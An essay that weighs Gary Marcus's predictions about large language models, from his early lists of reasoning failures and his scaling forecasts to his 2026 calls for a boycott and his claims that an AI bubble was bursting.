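Marcus has often argued from lists of simple questions that a model gets wrong. In 2020 he gave GPT-2 a prompt in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2 put the new total at seventeen. Later that year he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 the start of a story about a thirsty person who accidentally adds a spoonful of grape juice to some cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying. Later models fixed most of these failures, and the models of 2026 answer such questions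 easily.

The blogger Scott Alexander tried Marcus's GPT questions on a five-year-old and reported on Astral Codex Ten that she got 73% right, while GPT-3 got 63%. One child is too small a sample to show much, but his point was sensible. A five-year-old has all the brain parts an adult has and reasons in the same way, only less well, so a low score on these questions needn't mean that an ability is absent.

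Marcus replied to the fixes by saying that the underlying weakness remained. Alexander, who was arguing against this view, summarized it as saying that even a model with enough data to answer every reasoning problem would be something like a giant lookup table. Marcus similarly wrote in the New York Times in September 2025 that LLMs were "souped-up statistical regurgitation machines" that would continue to have trouble with truth, hallucinations and reasoning (quoted in Simanaitis Says, 2025).

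The prediction has some support. Developers can read a published list and train on it, and the best models of November 2026 still miscounted coffee mugs. But "go on stumbling" doesn't specify a rate, so the prediction would still be true if errors fell a thousandfold. A useful version would specify a kind of problem that LLMs will still fail at by a certain date, however much developers improve them.

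He did not predict that the models would stop improving altogether. In a World Science Festival conversation, he said it had always been obvious that more data would make them better at approximating how people use words, and that this wouldn't produce AGI.

Marcus's forecasts about scaling have held up fairly well. The title of his 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", was unfortunate, since GPT-4 came out a year later, but the essay argued that ever larger models wouldn't suffice for AGI. Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, reports Marcus's view that LLMs had reached a "point of diminishing returns". In February 2025, Marcus wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into a premise he had long thought unlikely. The disappointment over Orion and the companies' turn to post-training are what one would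 expect if he was right about pretraining.

Marcus was less accurate about what would happen next than he had been about scaling. In June 2024 he published a post called "The Great AI Retrenchment has begun", which Mind Matters (2024) took to mean that no big developments were coming. Three months later OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and AI companies kept increasing their spending.

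The podcast Keen On America calls Marcus's warnings "eerily accurate" and says 2025 went as he had predicted in 2024. That is generous but defensible for 2025, at least until November, and would be much harder to say of 2026. In December 2025 he argued, in Axios's paraphrase, that LLMs weren't delivering the promised revolution and probably never would. Programmers had already begun to disagree, and within a year Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus could answer that Claude with a proof checker isn't a pure LLM. His September 2025 judgement that AGI by 2027 looked "remote" still holds under his own definition of AGI, which requires reliability, but might not under others.

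### "The great Generative AI unraveling"

In the autumn of 2026, Marcus wrote more about harm than about stalled progress. On 9 September, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) called for a boycott because the leading labs were doing something "incredibly dangerous" without public consent. He told PBS News (2026), in *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, that companies couldn't be left to police themselves. The following week he warned that AI would cost lives, according to Moriarty's (2026) *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

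Marcus's warnings about AI's harms are mostly consistent with his playing down what the models can do. An unreliable system can be dangerous where people rely on it, and he says he doesn't worry much about extinction. But in October, Marcus (2026), in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, added a "deluge of hacks" to his list of generative AI's harms, and if the models contributed much to those hacks, they must have become fairly good at hacking.

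In his post of 13 November, *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) recalls his August 2023 warning that generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud. He had expected companies using similar methods and data to end up with similar products, so that OpenAI would lose its lead, prices would fall and profits would be hard to find. His predictions about OpenAI's lead and prices have largely come true. He writes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have never been demonstrably profitable, apart from one quarter at Anthropic that he attributes to heavy subsidies.

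He also admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected, but this understates his mistake. In 2023 he complained about valuations in the billions, while in the November post he says that Anthropic, after the fall, would be lucky to go public at $1.5 trillion instead of the $2 trillion it had hoped for.

As evidence of the unraveling, he cited six-month falls of 29% for Nvidia, 35% for Oracle and 54% for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Three days later, in *Game over, man*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the bubble seemed to have popped. He attributed this to upheaval at Nvidia, which had an interim chief executive and might stop financing its own customers, and to the Democrats' success in the midterm elections. Neither cause concerns whether a new model is better than the last.

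In the post of 13 November, Marcus also says that the systems are still unreliable and poor at following instructions. He concedes that they may be improving, but argues that they may not improve "fast enough to justify the trillions being invested". He may be right, but this is a different claim from the one he made to Newport, since a company can make faster progress and still lose money on every model.
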